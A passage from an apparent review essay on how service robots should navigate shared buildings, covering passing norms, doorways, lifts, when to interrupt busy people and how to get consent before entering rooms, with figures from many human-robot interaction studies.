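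The 166 online participants ranked the complete version of the robot best and the one that didn't keep right worst. They ranked the fast robot and the robot that didn't point about equally. They even rated the robot that didn't keep right as less safe than the fast one. Ikeda and colleagues conclude that social norms matter more than speed or pointing.

This is uncertain because Spot's default path ran down the middle of the hallway, so the robot that ignored the norm presumably also left people less room. Participants had also just watched a clip of people walking on the right, which may have made them think of the norm. A robot that kept left would have been a fairer test, because it would have broken the norm while still leaving people room.

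The correct side also depends on the country. The Toyota robot keeps left, as is customary in Japan. In *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, Xiao, Mead and Mirsky (2023) repeated in Israel an American study of how people pass each other. Members of the research team, rather than a robot, walked straight at oncoming pedestrians and swerved left or right about a metre before reaching them, sometimes deliberately looking the wrong way. The team recorded 145 encounters in a university hallway in the US and 100 on a pavement at an Israeli university.

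The two people gently bumped into each other in about 2% of encounters in the US and 38% in Israel. In the US, there was some kind of conflict in 46% of encounters when the team member swerved left, compared with 31% when they swerved right. In Israel, the side made no significant difference, with bumps in 35% of encounters on the left and 40% on the right. Looking the wrong way raised the share of bumps in Israel from 23% to 54%, and the share of all conflicts in the US from 25% to 48%.

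Xiao and colleagues infer that a robot tuned for American distances would struggle to get through an Israeli crowd, and that an Israeli robot might seem pushy in the US. But they compared one hallway with one pavement, so part of the difference may come from the places and how crowded they were. People who don't mind brushing against a stranger's shoulder may also mind brushing against a loaded robot. It is safer for designers to set the preferred side and the distances separately for each building, or to let the robot learn them from how people there walk.

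### Doorways

A person and a robot can't pass by keeping to one side at a doorway, so one of them has to wait. Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, tested two ways of deciding who goes first, each with 20 people. Participants carried paperwork from one room to another and back while a robot came the other way through a single door. Whoever started nearer the door had the right of way, so the participant had it on the way out and the robot had it on the way back.

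In the first study, a robot that found someone in its path backed up 15 centimetres and waited, for 2 seconds if it had the right of way and 8 if it didn't. If the person moved forward first, the robot backed off and turned aside. Otherwise, it moved forward after the wait. In the second version, the robot decided earlier who would go first. It pulled over well before the door if the person was nearer, and sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second if it was nearer itself. It also signalled each change with lights and chirps.

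When participants were free to choose, they respected the first robot's right of way in 50.8% of encounters and the second one's in 65.4%. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. In the second study, both parties reached their destinations after 12.8 seconds on average when the person let the robot through, and after 18.7 seconds when the person didn't. These averages include a round in which Thomas told participants to let the robot go first. In the other rounds they chose for themselves, so the two sets of encounters may have differed in other ways too. Still, the gap makes sense, because a robot that has to back out of a doorway loses time. However, a person who pushes ahead may still arrive sooner, and so has little reason to give way.

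Eight of the 20 participants always gave way to the more assertive robot, compared with six in the first study, but some of those who gave way only some of the time felt forced to. Three said a robot should never have the right of way, up from one. One participant said "Having dinner is not like eating food" to explain that social customs are more than the physical act.

People who share a building with a robot would meet it at the same doors many times. In *AToM* (2025), ten people each met a robot at a doorway for 20 rounds, with no instructions about who should go first. One person always went first after round 5. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 and began giving way after round 15. The robot kept updating its predictions and moved more efficiently once a person had settled into a habit. A fixed rule would have missed these habits, but a robot that learns who usually gives way could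 end up taking advantage of the most polite people.

### Lifts

Lifts are harder because the order depends on who has been waiting, and the robot may not have seen everyone arrive. Colombino, Gallo and colleagues, in *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, analysed about 16 hours of video from a lift lobby at NAVER LABS Europe. People loosely followed first come, first served. They drifted around the middle of the lobby and moved to a door when its light suggested that the next lift would come there. If the lift came at the other end, they had to walk over and sort out the order again. A robot that kept a strict list of arrivals would often try to board when nobody else thought it was its turn.

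Colombino and colleagues doubt that a robot should try to copy all this, because if it looks socially competent, people will expect more of it than it can do. Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) found in an online study, *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators*, that people applied different standards to robots and humans on distance and priority, and preferred the robot to behave like a machine. Gallo, Bioche and colleagues (2023) followed this up in person in *Investigating the integration of human-like and machine-like robot behaviors*, using an office delivery robot with a hidden operator. According to NAVER LABS Europe, participants liked a fixed waiting position because they could see the robot and predict what it would do, but they still wanted it to adapt when the situation changed.

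The robot also has to show whether it means to board. The laboratory tried a slow movement backwards with pulsing blue lights for "after you", and a slow movement forwards with an alert sound for "me first". Most participants understood both. They found backing up polite. Moving forward seemed quicker but more aggressive, and they thought it justified only in urgent cases. A robot can also send these signals by accident. When a robot that had claimed priority paused for safety, some people took the pause as giving way and went ahead.

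Many robots simply announce that they are about to board a lift. Colombino and colleagues object that this leaves everyone else in the lift to make the encounter work. They also expect the announcement to become tiresome quickly in an office, where people would hear it every day, while a hotel guest may hear it once during a stay.

A Mitsubishi Electric study, *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators* (2025), seems to point the other way. In it, 31 people took a hotel lift with a delivery robot. In some trials, a speaker beside the doors told them the robot would take the next lift and asked them to board before it. With the voice, participants rated the lift and the robot as more likeable, more intelligent and safer, and the wait felt shorter. Coloured lights hardly changed these ratings and made the wait feel longer. But each participant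 took only four rides with the robot, and the objection is about what people will think after several hundred. A building could use the voice in a new robot's first weeks, or for visitors, and quieter signals otherwise.

### Should the robot always give way?

Most people expect service robots to give way, according to earlier research reviewed in *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024). This is a sensible default, since a slow robot usually delays people more by going first than it delays itself by waiting. But a robot that always gives way can wait a very long time. Suppose it needs a gap of 8 seconds to get through a door, and people arrive at random. It waits about 12 seconds if someone comes every 5 seconds on average, about 100 seconds if someone comes every 2 seconds, and about 50 minutes if someone comes every second. After a lecture this hardly matters, because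 the hall will be empty in a few minutes. At a busy main entrance, the robot has to take a turn at some point or use another door.

Sometimes the other person has already yielded. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* includes a scenario in which a robot and a person both stop at a crossing and the person waves the robot on. If the robot keeps waiting, it delays them both.

If people are blocking the way, the robot can ask before it pushes forward. NAVER LABS Europe tested a robot that began with soft beeps and lights, then made small movements, and finally showed a short request on its screen. Sound combined with text worked best. People were fairly willing to step aside, but less willing to move an object that someone else had left in the way.

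An urgent errand gives a robot a stronger claim to go first, though people may not accept it. Babel and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to put their own task before a robot's, even when they consider the robot's more urgent. In their own online experiment, 335 people imagined coming home in a hurry with heavy shopping. The lift had room for either them or a robot delivering food. The robot said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and explained that the food was getting cold. Participants who let it go first had to wait a real 30 seconds.

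Asking made people more willing to let the robot go first in five of the six experimental groups. They accepted a polite request better than a command. People resented the robot most when they had read that it would wait for humans and then watched it order them aside and drive in. The robot did best when people had read that it would not always give priority to humans and it then asked politely. So if building managers want robots carrying urgent medicines to go first, they should tell people in advance and have the robot give its reason on the spot.

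Urgency matters more at a lift than in a corridor. If a robot is hurrying to lecture hall 2 because the projector is dark, it gains little by squeezing past someone in a corridor, where yielding delays it by perhaps 15 seconds. Missing a lift may delay it by several minutes, so it makes sense to ask to go first there.

A heavy load is a weaker reason for a robot to go first than for a person. People let a colleague with a heavy box through because holding it is tiring, and a robot doesn't get tired. But the load does affect how early the robot has to start yielding. A robot moving at 1 metre per second stops within 0.5 metres if it can brake at 1 m/s². If it carries full cups and can brake at only 0.25 m/s², it needs 2 metres. A loaded robot that is already halfway through a door should keep going, because backing out would hold everybody up for longer. If a person is carrying the heavy box,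 the robot should wait even if it got there first.

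## When a busy person may be interrupted

A robot that meets someone in a corridor delays them by a few seconds. But when it delivers a parcel or asks a question, someone has to stop what they are doing, and how disruptive that is depends on the activity. Interruptibility is how acceptable it is to interrupt a given person at a given moment.

Suppose a robot brings a form for Ms Okoro, an office worker, to sign. She is available at her desk, and she has looked up, so the robot has her attention. She also likes the robot and is usually willing to help it. But if she is on a call with a client, her interruptibility is still low. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* that a person can also be interruptible without having noticed the robot or wanting anything from it. For example, a colleague staring out of the window may be a good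 person to ask.

A detector for attention therefore does a different job. The system in *Initiation of Interaction Detection Framework using a Nonverbal Cue for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) classifies someone as wanting to interact if they face the robot for a set time and then keep facing it for a second set time. The training examples for *Real-Time Human-Robot Interaction Intent Detection Using RGB-based Pose and Emotion Cues* (2025) came from ten people in a library study area, a corridor and a cafeteria, who pressed a button when they decided to interact with a robot. Both systems find people who want something from the robot, but on an errand it's usually the robot that needs something. If it waited for Ms Okoro to look at it, she might never get the form.

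### The cost of disturbing and the cost of waiting

The basic decision rule is to interrupt now only if the expected cost of disturbing the person is below the cost of waiting. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces this way of thinking to work by Horvitz in 1999 on software that shares the initiative with its user. Waiting costs more than the delay, because the robot will still have to disturb Ms Okoro later to get her signature. In symbols, the robot should interrupt if

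p·B + (1 − p)·F < w·d + L

where p is the probability that she is busy, B the cost of interrupting her if she is, and F the cost if she isn't. On the other side, w is the length of the wait in minutes, d the cost of each minute of delay, and L the expected cost of interrupting her at the end of it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose she is wearing a headset and saying nothing. She might be listening to a client or to music, and the robot puts the probability of a call at 60%. Interrupting a call carries a penalty of 20 and interrupting her otherwise carries a penalty of 2, so going in now has an expected penalty of 12.8. In ten minutes the probability of a call will have dropped to 10%, so L, the expected penalty for interrupting her then, is 3.8. If each minute of delay adds 0.5, the total for waiting is 8.8 and the robot should wait. If a courier is about to leave with the form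 and each minute adds 2, the total is 23.8 and the robot should go in now. The two options are equal when each minute adds 0.9.

With the same numbers and a rate of 0.5 per minute, the robot should interrupt only if the probability of a call is below about 38%.

The robot could also listen first. Suppose one minute of listening is enough to be certain whether she is on a call, and that the minute adds a penalty of 0.5 points. In the 40% of cases where she is free, the robot then disturbs her, which adds 2 points. In the other 60%, it waits nine more minutes before going in, which adds 8.3. The average penalty is about 6.3 points, lower than for either going in at once or waiting ten minutes regardless. However, a robot that listens at office doors may lose more than half a point in goodwill. People who tried the office assistant built by Pan and colleagues already worried about where its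 information went.

According to research reviewed in *TanCRAFT* (2026), interrupting people with unsolicited messages can slow them down and cause errors, annoyance and anxiety, and how much it does so depends on how far they have got with a task. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) adds the effort of answering a robot's questions, teaching it and, if they don't trust it, watching it, and notes that existing systems model only some of these burdens. The client on Ms Okoro's call is a bystander who also loses time, and B should include that loss.

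Lowering the threshold for interrupting reduces missed opportunities to speak but increases false interruptions. *When2Speak* (2026) trained language models to decide when to speak in group chats. A second round of training, which rewarded well-timed contributions, cut the share of missed opportunities from 52% to around 20% but raised the rate of false interruptions from 4.4% to around 20%. A robot beside the desk is harder to ignore than an unwanted chat message.

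### Estimating interruptibility from a camera

Banerjee and colleagues built a robot that judges whether a person can be interrupted, using its own camera and no information about anyone's schedule. One neural network finds the people in the picture. Others estimate which way each person's face points (at the robot, left, right or down), locate each person's joints, and count nearby objects such as laptops, phones, books and cups. The robot combines the results into a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to label the person interruptible or not.

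The classifier uses a short run of these lists, so a single glance has less influence. Even so, an earlier version's output kept changing while the scene hardly changed. The new version, which added posture, was much steadier. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.79 to 0.87. As a precaution, the robot approached only after the classifier had rated the person "interruptible" for 2.5 seconds without a break.

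The team then tested the robot on 42 people aged 21 to 29 in a mock factory. Participants built structures from wooden pieces, following instructions on a tablet. The experimenters twice faked a technical problem and sent the participant to rest on a couch for about six minutes. Throughout, the robot kept coming in to ask for help with a small build of its own. It waited two minutes for an answer, and participants could ignore it.

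There were three groups of 14. In the first, the robot approached after a random wait. In the second, it used the classifier to decide when to approach. In the third, a hidden person watched the camera feed and signaled when it should approach.

| | Random timing | Classifier | Hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions that fell during a building task | 41% | 32% | 4.3% |
| Average wait before approaching, participant building | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
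| Average wait before approaching, participant on a break | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Median rating for timing and consideration (two five-point questions combined) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The classifier improved the robot's timing only modestly, leaving it far from the hidden person's. Participants still rated the robot with the classifier well above the random one.

The number of tasks that participants completed, counting both their own builds and the robot's, did not differ between the groups. People who were too busy ignored the robot until they were ready to help or it left, so the robot lost time instead. When it came in during a task, participants took a median of 48 seconds to start helping if it interrupted at random, 21 seconds if a classifier chose the moment and 12 seconds if a hidden person did, although the difference between random timing and the classifier could be due to chance. Good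 timing improved the robot's efficiency and reputation, but there was no sign that it made people more productive.

The classifier's task may also have been easier than it would be in an office. The team trained one detector specifically to spot the study's tablet, and the experimenters took the tablet away during breaks, so a missing tablet strongly suggested that the participant was free. Ms Okoro's laptop would be a weaker clue, because it stays on her desk whether she is negotiating a contract or reading the news.

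### People disagree about the right moment

Two people took turns as the hidden controller. Their instructions were to judge each moment as if it were a still picture, ignore the schedule as far as they could, and treat the robot's tasks as no less important than the participant's. One of them never sent the robot over during a build. The other liked to send it just as a participant was finishing and sometimes misjudged the timing, so 8.7% of the interruptions fell during a build. Participants responded faster to the cautious controller's robot, after a median of 10 seconds compared with 21, but rated the two about equally.

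A robot that learns from human examples would get conflicting ones here, because two reasonable controllers acted differently under the same instructions. More video would not settle which of them was right. Two members of the research team agreed almost perfectly when they labelled video of participants as interruptible or not. The controllers may well have agreed about what the participant was doing too, but differed in how much they minded arriving a few seconds early. In the decision rule, that is a disagreement about B and d, which the people in the building would have to settle. *When Should AI Chime In?* collected judgements about timing from the people in real group chats. It allows several acceptable moments and treats lasting disagreement as real variation.

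The result from the mock factory may not apply to lecture hall 2. Somebody assembling wooden pieces can choose a convenient moment to put one down, and can see where it goes when they return. A lecturer can hardly ignore a robot at the lectern for two minutes, and may lose their place in front of 200 people. Banerjee and colleagues note that badly timed interruptions on a screen slowed people down in earlier studies of computer work, while studies of manual tasks found little effect. They leave the comparison between manual and mental work to future research.

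### Listening for a good moment

Banerjee and colleagues' classifier used only pictures, but Nigam and Riek (2015) had also tried sound in *Social Context Perception for Mobile Robots*. An operator drove their robot up to people in a university's student centre and library, and the robot asked whether this was a good time to bother them. It recorded 169 of these encounters in two batches, several months apart, and people said yes in only 55. Their own answers are better evidence than an onlooker's guess, although the robot had to interrupt them to get those answers.

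Nigam and Riek cut the ten seconds before each question into one-second samples, trained classifiers on the first batch, and tested them on the second. Seven simple measures of sound, such as average volume and the proportion of silence, gave accuracy of up to 70.64%. Pictures gave at most 54.86%, and the two together did hardly better.

Using sound, the robot correctly judged whether a person was willing to be interrupted in 70.64% of the test samples, the best result. A program that always answers "don't interrupt" would get the same score, because the person had said no in 770 of the 1,090 samples. The result therefore shows no ability to find the people who would have said yes. Pictures scored lower. The robot was only slightly better at recognising whether it was in a study, dining or waiting area. Pictures reached 78.07%, but sound scored 74.31%, which a program would also get by always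 naming the most common area.

The recordings also show that such systems can perform badly on new data. One classifier scored 98% on samples held back from the first batch of recordings but 52% on the second batch. Samples taken a second apart are nearly identical, so in the first test the classifier may have been recognising encounters it had already seen. A robot tested only on recordings from the same week as its training data could wrongly appear ready for work.

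A robot also can't tell much from volume about what kind of conversation is going on. In *BUSSARD*, Schiffer, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Leibe (2023) give the example of a robot with a personal message for someone who is arguing with an office mate. The robot should probably hold the message back, to stay out of the argument and because the office mate would hear it. To teach robots to recognise such situations, they began collecting office scenes from television soap operas, where the relationships between characters are known. Because they wanted realistic acting and a camera that didn't move or zoom, a hundred episodes of the German series *Sturm der Liebe* yielded only 6 minutes and 34 seconds of footage, in clips of 10 to 15 seconds. At the time of writing, they were still labelling the clips and had not trained a robot on them.

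### Open doors

Most visitors would look for an open office door, and Banerjee and colleagues report that earlier work on robots treated one as a sign that the occupant would accept an interruption. They object that this ignores social cues and what the occupant is doing. People open doors to let in air or to catch a colleague who is due to walk past, and close them because the corridor is noisy. A lecture hall door may stand open for latecomers.

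An open door is better evidence that somebody is in than that they are free. Suppose Ms Okoro leaves her door open 70% of the time when she is free and 50% of the time when she is on a call. If the robot finds it open, the probability that she is on a call drops only from 60% to about 52%, still well above 38%, the highest probability at which the robot should go in. The robot would learn more by knocking, since she could answer.

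When a robot prefers open doors, leaving a door open signals that the robot may interrupt. If it calls on the three people in the corridor who like to keep their doors open, they will soon start closing them.

### Whom to ask for help

CoBot, an office robot without arms, had to interrupt people for help because it couldn't press lift buttons. It could wait at the lift for somebody who was going there anyway, or fetch somebody from an office. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) surveyed 50 people about this choice for *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*. When somebody might already be at the lift or coffee machine, respondents wanted the robot to look there first in 60% of cases for the lift and 80% for the coffee machine, since a person already using the machine could help with little effort. Their willingness to be fetched from an office depended on whether they were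 in a meeting, how often the robot had asked that week and how recently it had asked.

People were less willing to help the robot again soon if their trip to the lift had been unnecessary. If nobody else had been at the lift, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if they had arrived to find someone who could have pressed the button.

Rosenthal and Veloso turned these answers into a planner that keeps the different ideas apart. Availability is the probability that a person is in the office, and interruptibility the probability that they aren't busy. Willingness depends on interruptibility and on how often and how recently the robot has asked. Leaving out two smaller terms, for helpers who turn out to be unnecessary or unable to help, the expected cost of trying an office is

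C = T + α·[A + v·R + (1 − v)·N] + (1 − α)·N

where T is the cost of driving there, α the person's availability, A the cost of asking them, v their willingness, R the cost of their walk to the lift, and N the cost of having to try somewhere else.

This example also uses invented numbers, with N = 12. A manager next to the lift is nearly always in but usually busy (T = 1, α = 0.9, A = 6, v = 0.2, R = 1), and the expected cost of asking them is about 16.4. A colleague further away is often out but helpful (T = 3, α = 0.6, A = 2, v = 0.8, R = 2), and the expected cost of trying them is 11.4. The robot should therefore go past the manager's door to the colleague's, even though the manager is more likely to be in.

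The planner also has to decide how long CoBot should wait at the lift before going to fetch someone. It uses a solution to the ski rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last rents until the rent adds up to the purchase price, then buys. If fetching someone takes three minutes, CoBot waits three minutes and then sets off. In the worst case this takes six minutes, twice as long as going straight away, but if someone turns up after one minute, CoBot has disturbed nobody.

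In simulation, this halved the number of offices the robot visited on a floor where someone came to the lift every five minutes on average, compared with a robot that always went straight to the offices. On a floor where someone came every ten minutes, it cut the number by a fifth. In the real building, a CoBot that only waited got help after about a minute on average, over 66 trips between floors. Help came faster than expected because curious people were following the robot. By the time the team tried the new planner, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to look for someone. Rosenthal and Veloso call that trial preliminary and report no ratings from the people whose offices the robot visited.

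Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, criticise earlier planners for attributing all variation in people's helpfulness to a single trait, availability. Rosenthal and Veloso's formula does have a separate term for willingness, but their simulation filled it in with random numbers. Nanavati and colleagues measured willingness in an online game. In it, 140 people played a computer technician hurrying around an office, where a lost mail robot sometimes asked them to show it to a room. They led it to the right room 29.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time.

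The fitted model gives the probability of help as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bq)))

The term h is the person's own helpfulness, which averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Busyness, b, is the shortest possible time to reach the next task divided by the time available, so it is 0 on a break. The last term, q, is the share of recent meetings at which the robot asked for help. An average person on a break helps 49% of the time. When b is one seventh, which leaves just enough time to help, the rate drops to 24% if the robot asks at one meeting in five and to 11% if it asks at every meeting. In the 24% case, a person one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 78% of the time, and a person one standard deviation less helpful would help 3% of the time.

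The robot can't observe a person's helpfulness, h, so it starts with a guess and revises it after each answer. It sometimes asks a stranger partly to learn how helpful they are. Nanavati and colleagues tested this with another 100 players. The robot that considered both the person and the circumstances asked 7.8 times per session, and players turned it down or ignored it 3.9 times. A robot that ignored differences between people asked 9.6 times and got no help 6.4 times. One that ignored the circumstances did slightly worse than that. The players had only points to lose, so the numbers may be quite different in an office, where helping a robot can make someone late.

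A model like this predicts who will say yes, so the robot will keep returning to people who agree even when they would much rather not. Nanavati and colleagues warn that the burden could fall disproportionately on women, who tend to be more helpful or face stronger expectations that they will be, and suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly. An errand robot should weigh that penalty, along with the disturbance to the person's work, when deciding whether to ask.

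### The same robot on two wards

Interruptions also disrupt some departments more than others. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) reports fieldwork in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff in the post-partum units, which care for mothers and newborns, made the robot part of their work and social life, but staff in the medical units resisted it. The medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions, thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and had to deal with its breakdowns in busy, cluttered corridors.

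*How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a press account of the research, identifies the robot as TUG, which announced its own arrivals and couldn't tell whether it was a good time to interrupt. One worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy", while a member of the nursing staff elsewhere recalled telling it to shut up. Interruptions were only part of the difference, because the post-natal unit also had fewer emergencies and a maintenance worker who was always there to load the robot, as Boinot notes in *A robot as a co-worker?*. Still, a single fixed value of B for all of a hospital's wards would be wrong for at least one of them. Departments could set their own starting values, and the robot could adjust them as people react.

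Robots can also lower B by interrupting more gently. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025), a robot brought a cup to people absorbed in a typing game. In the plainest version, it stood silently for ten seconds and left. Other versions added a sound, a slight bow or spoken instructions. *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models* (2025) tried using AI models to decide whether and how an office robot should approach someone, based partly on whether the person was looking at the robot.

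If Ms Okoro's robot can roll up silently and hold out the form until she has a hand free, the penalty for disturbing a call might fall from 20 to 5. Going in at once would then carry a penalty of 3.8, and waiting ten minutes a penalty of 7.3, so the robot should go in even though she is probably on the phone. It must leave if she waves it away. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in everyday life with people, includes training examples in which someone interrupts the robot to tell it to stop.

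## Permission to enter a room and conduct inside it

A robot has to enter Ms Okoro's office before it can hold out a form at her desk. Access means the robot can physically get in. Authorisation means someone in charge of the room allows it to enter for this errand. Welcome means the people inside are happy for it to come in now.

A robot often has access to a room, authorisation to enter it or a welcome from its occupant without having all three. A robot whose badge opens every office may have access and authorisation to enter Ms Okoro's office but be unwelcome while she is dismissing a member of staff. A student who waves the robot into a chemistry laboratory makes it welcome but can't lift the laboratory's ban on robots. The armless CoBot could have had permission and a friendly occupant but still been unable to open a closed door.

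Getting a robot through a door is mostly an engineering problem. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for evacuations that was programmed to press door buttons, give way to people or drive through a door that someone was holding. It succeeded in 97 of 105 trials, some of them simulated. In an evacuation, nobody expects a robot to ask before it comes in. On an ordinary errand, someone who holds the door for the robot is being helpful, but can't give it permission on behalf of the people inside.

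Staff may not welcome a robot that their employer has authorised. In the office pilot by Pan and colleagues, one participant thought it would feel supportive if the robot came to their office door and suggested a walk. Another said the robot's concern for staff well-being could feel intrusive or insincere if it came from the human resources department.

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies to robots the legal doctrine of consent, which can turn a trespass into an ordinary visit. Actual consent is a person's own willingness, whether they say "come in" or just nod towards a chair. Apparent consent covers a visitor who has good reason to think someone is willing when they aren't. Under presumed consent, the visitor knows that nobody has agreed but reasonably believes the person would if asked, and also has a justification, for example that the intrusion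 was minor and customary. Constructive consent overrides an explicit objection, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Sarathy and colleagues add reluctant consent, where someone silently puts up with something. They think a considerate robot should take that reluctance into account, even though a court might not.

Consent also has limits. In one example, a head waiter says "may I?" and a guest holds out his arms. The waiter may now take the guest's coat but not search him. Similarly, "come in" allows the robot to cross the office and deliver the form, but not to photograph the whiteboard on the way.

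### Signals at the door

A robot in the corridor has to work from indirect evidence.

| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | The robot can get in | Whether anyone wants a visitor |
| Sign | What somebody wanted when they put it up | Whether it still applies, and whether it covers robots |
| Room booking | Somebody reserved the room for this time | Whether they came, and whether a courier may go in |
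| Voices | Somebody is probably inside | Whether the conversation is private, or a video |
| "Come in" | The speaker is willing to see whoever knocked | Whether they expected a robot, and whether others in the room agree |

People who call "come in" usually expect a person, so a robot that enters on that invitation has only apparent consent. It can avoid this by saying it is a robot when it knocks.

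An unanswered knock is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that an office is empty, a 30% chance that someone is inside who would welcome the robot and a 20% chance that someone is inside who wouldn't. Occupants who would welcome it answer 90% of knocks, and the others answer half. If nobody answers, the probability that the office is empty rises to about 79%. But if someone is inside, the odds are more than three to one that they don't want the robot there, so it should not treat silence as permission.

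Building managers can authorise much of a robot's access in advance by listing the rooms it may enter and for what purposes. But whether the people in a room welcome the robot can change within a minute, so it has to check at the door.

### An open door, a lecture and an empty office

Suppose Ms Okoro's door is open and a colleague is telling her about a medical diagnosis. The robot can get in and has a legitimate reason to see her, but it isn't welcome. Waiting beside the door, though usually polite, would put a microphone within earshot of the conversation. The robot should move down the corridor, send her a message and come back later.

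Lecture hall 2 is open to everyone at the university, and the robot may have standing permission to make deliveries there. During a lecture, however, even a knock interrupts 200 people, so the robot can't ask at the door to come in without causing some of the disruption it is trying to avoid. It should assume it isn't welcome unless it can silently ask Dr Lind or an assistant. If the projector is dark and Dr Lind waves the robot in, it can enter, since people generally accept that a lecturer can decide this for the room.

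A robot may need permission to enter an office even when nobody is there to disturb. Suppose it has a parcel for Ms Okoro, who has gone to lunch and left sick notes on her desk. In many departments, colleagues put parcels on each other's desks without asking, and could claim presumed consent because the intrusion is small and customary. But that custom developed among people, and Ms Okoro might well object to a camera passing over the sick notes. The robot should leave the parcel outside if that is safe, or bring it back after lunch.

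### An entry sequence

A cautious robot could follow these steps:

1. Stop short of the door, to one side, so that people can get out.
2. Check the door, any sign and the booking.
3. Knock or send a message, saying that it is a robot and what it has brought.
4. Wait for an answer. If the answer is no, or none comes, finish the errand from the doorway or return later.
5. Enter slowly.
6. Stay out of people's line of sight to whatever they are watching.
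7. Hand over the item.
8. Leave.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, but some field evidence on the early ones comes from Snackbot, a talking robot that delivered snacks on one floor of a university building for four months. In *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012) describe how it stopped at the office door, said "Excuse me" and named the person who had placed the order. A hidden operator chose its lines from a script. If the person was in a meeting or on the phone, the robot promised to return. If they were out, their snack went into a paper bag on or near the door handle, and nobody had to enter the office.

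All but one of the 21 employees who took part liked the robot's snack delivery service. The snacks were free, though, and the robot made every delivery at the door, so the study can't show whether people would have minded it coming in. Stopping at the door also means the occupant has to get up. One woman stayed at her desk and shouted to the robot, which replied, "Please stand in front of me." Another employee heard the robot in the corridor and ran out of a meeting with their boss to be there when it arrived.

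Whether a robot checks the door can affect what people think it is able to do. Snackbot once said "May I pass?" to a closed door, and an employee who had believed that the robot could recognise people stopped believing it.

The case for knocking and waiting rests mainly on the argument from consent and on ordinary manners. *LUDIUS* includes a robot that relays its question from the doorway when the person inside tells it not to enter. How long to wait is guesswork. Ten or fifteen seconds gives someone time to finish a sentence, but a person on crutches may need longer to reach the door.

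The evidence on entering slowly is better, but mixed. In *Exploring the Perceptions and Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, Silva, Oliinyk and colleagues (2024) tested the same navigation software at ESPOL, a university in Ecuador, and at Cardiff University in Wales. In Ecuador it ran on MeseroBot, a waiter robot with a tray, and in Cardiff on TIAGo, a robot with an arm and a partly human face. Each robot drove through an office and a hallway while participants walked about, fetched things or chatted, as instructed. Both moved at 0.22 metres per second, MeseroBot's top speed.

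Many participants said the low speed made them feel safe, and one in Cardiff liked having time to notice the robot and get out of its way. But 13 of the 31 people in Ecuador and 8 of the 23 in Cardiff called it slow. At that speed, a robot needs about 46 seconds to cross a five-metre office and come back out. At 0.4 metres per second it would take 25 seconds, which may disturb people less overall.

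Seven people in Ecuador and nine in Cardiff said the robot had intruded on their personal space. The Cardiff rooms were smaller and the robots looked different, so the higher share there may have little to do with national culture. Participants at both sites also disliked hesitant, abrupt movements, and one in Cardiff found it scary when the robot was behind them. One participant in Ecuador was chatting with a friend and forgot the robot was there, which is probably the best outcome for an errand robot. The tests covered only movement within a room or hallway, so they do not show how people react to a robot coming through their door.

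### What remote-controlled robots taught office workers

The evidence on sight lines and leaving comes from robots controlled by people. Lee and Takayama (2011), in *Now, I Have a Body*, studied a screen and camera on wheels, about 1.57 metres tall, that remote employees drove around three Californian companies. Some people had used it for 18 months. Lee and Takayama interviewed 20 people at the company that built the robot, followed two of its regular drivers through their working days, and collected 54 survey responses from all three companies.

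During presentations, drivers sometimes parked directly in front of a seated colleague and didn't notice until somebody spoke up. In meetings, the robot had a regular place in a front corner, where the driver could face everyone. That suits someone taking part, but a courier robot should probably stay near the door and along the wall, and it has to leave the exit clear. One employee, who had to ask a driver to back up before he could leave the room, complained that a person would have moved without being asked but the driver "doesn't move out of the way."

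Some drivers hung up at the end of a conversation as if on the phone, leaving the robot in a conference room with its battery running down. Others stayed connected too long, which made colleagues feel watched even though the driver had usually stopped paying attention to the video. Some colleagues learned to tell the driver to go away. An errand robot that stays in an office to plan its next route after delivering a parcel could easily give the same impression, so it should plan the route in the corridor.

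The handover should be short. Snackbot's visits lasted just over a minute on average, including small talk, and five of the 21 employees saw no point in the conversation. All of them thought the robot should check whether they were busy before chatting. Lee and colleagues also found that people felt obliged to let it finish, because the script gave them no easy way to stop it.

Drivers of the remote-controlled robots couldn't hear how loud they were, and colleagues began shutting their office doors on them. People still rated asking the driver to turn the volume down as more polite than pressing the robot's buttons (5.13 versus 4.11 on a seven-point scale). Asking makes sense when there is a colleague on the screen, but for an errand robot, a volume button that anyone may press seems better.

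The drivers were also colleagues whom people wanted to talk to, which presumably made people more patient with the robot. *Your mileage may vary* (Boudouraki, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) describes a later workplace pilot that began with a safety assessment and instructions for employees on considerate use. The pilot ended after three months, and the organisation gave up the robots after weighing their benefits against low adoption and other problems.

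### Why a camera changes the visit

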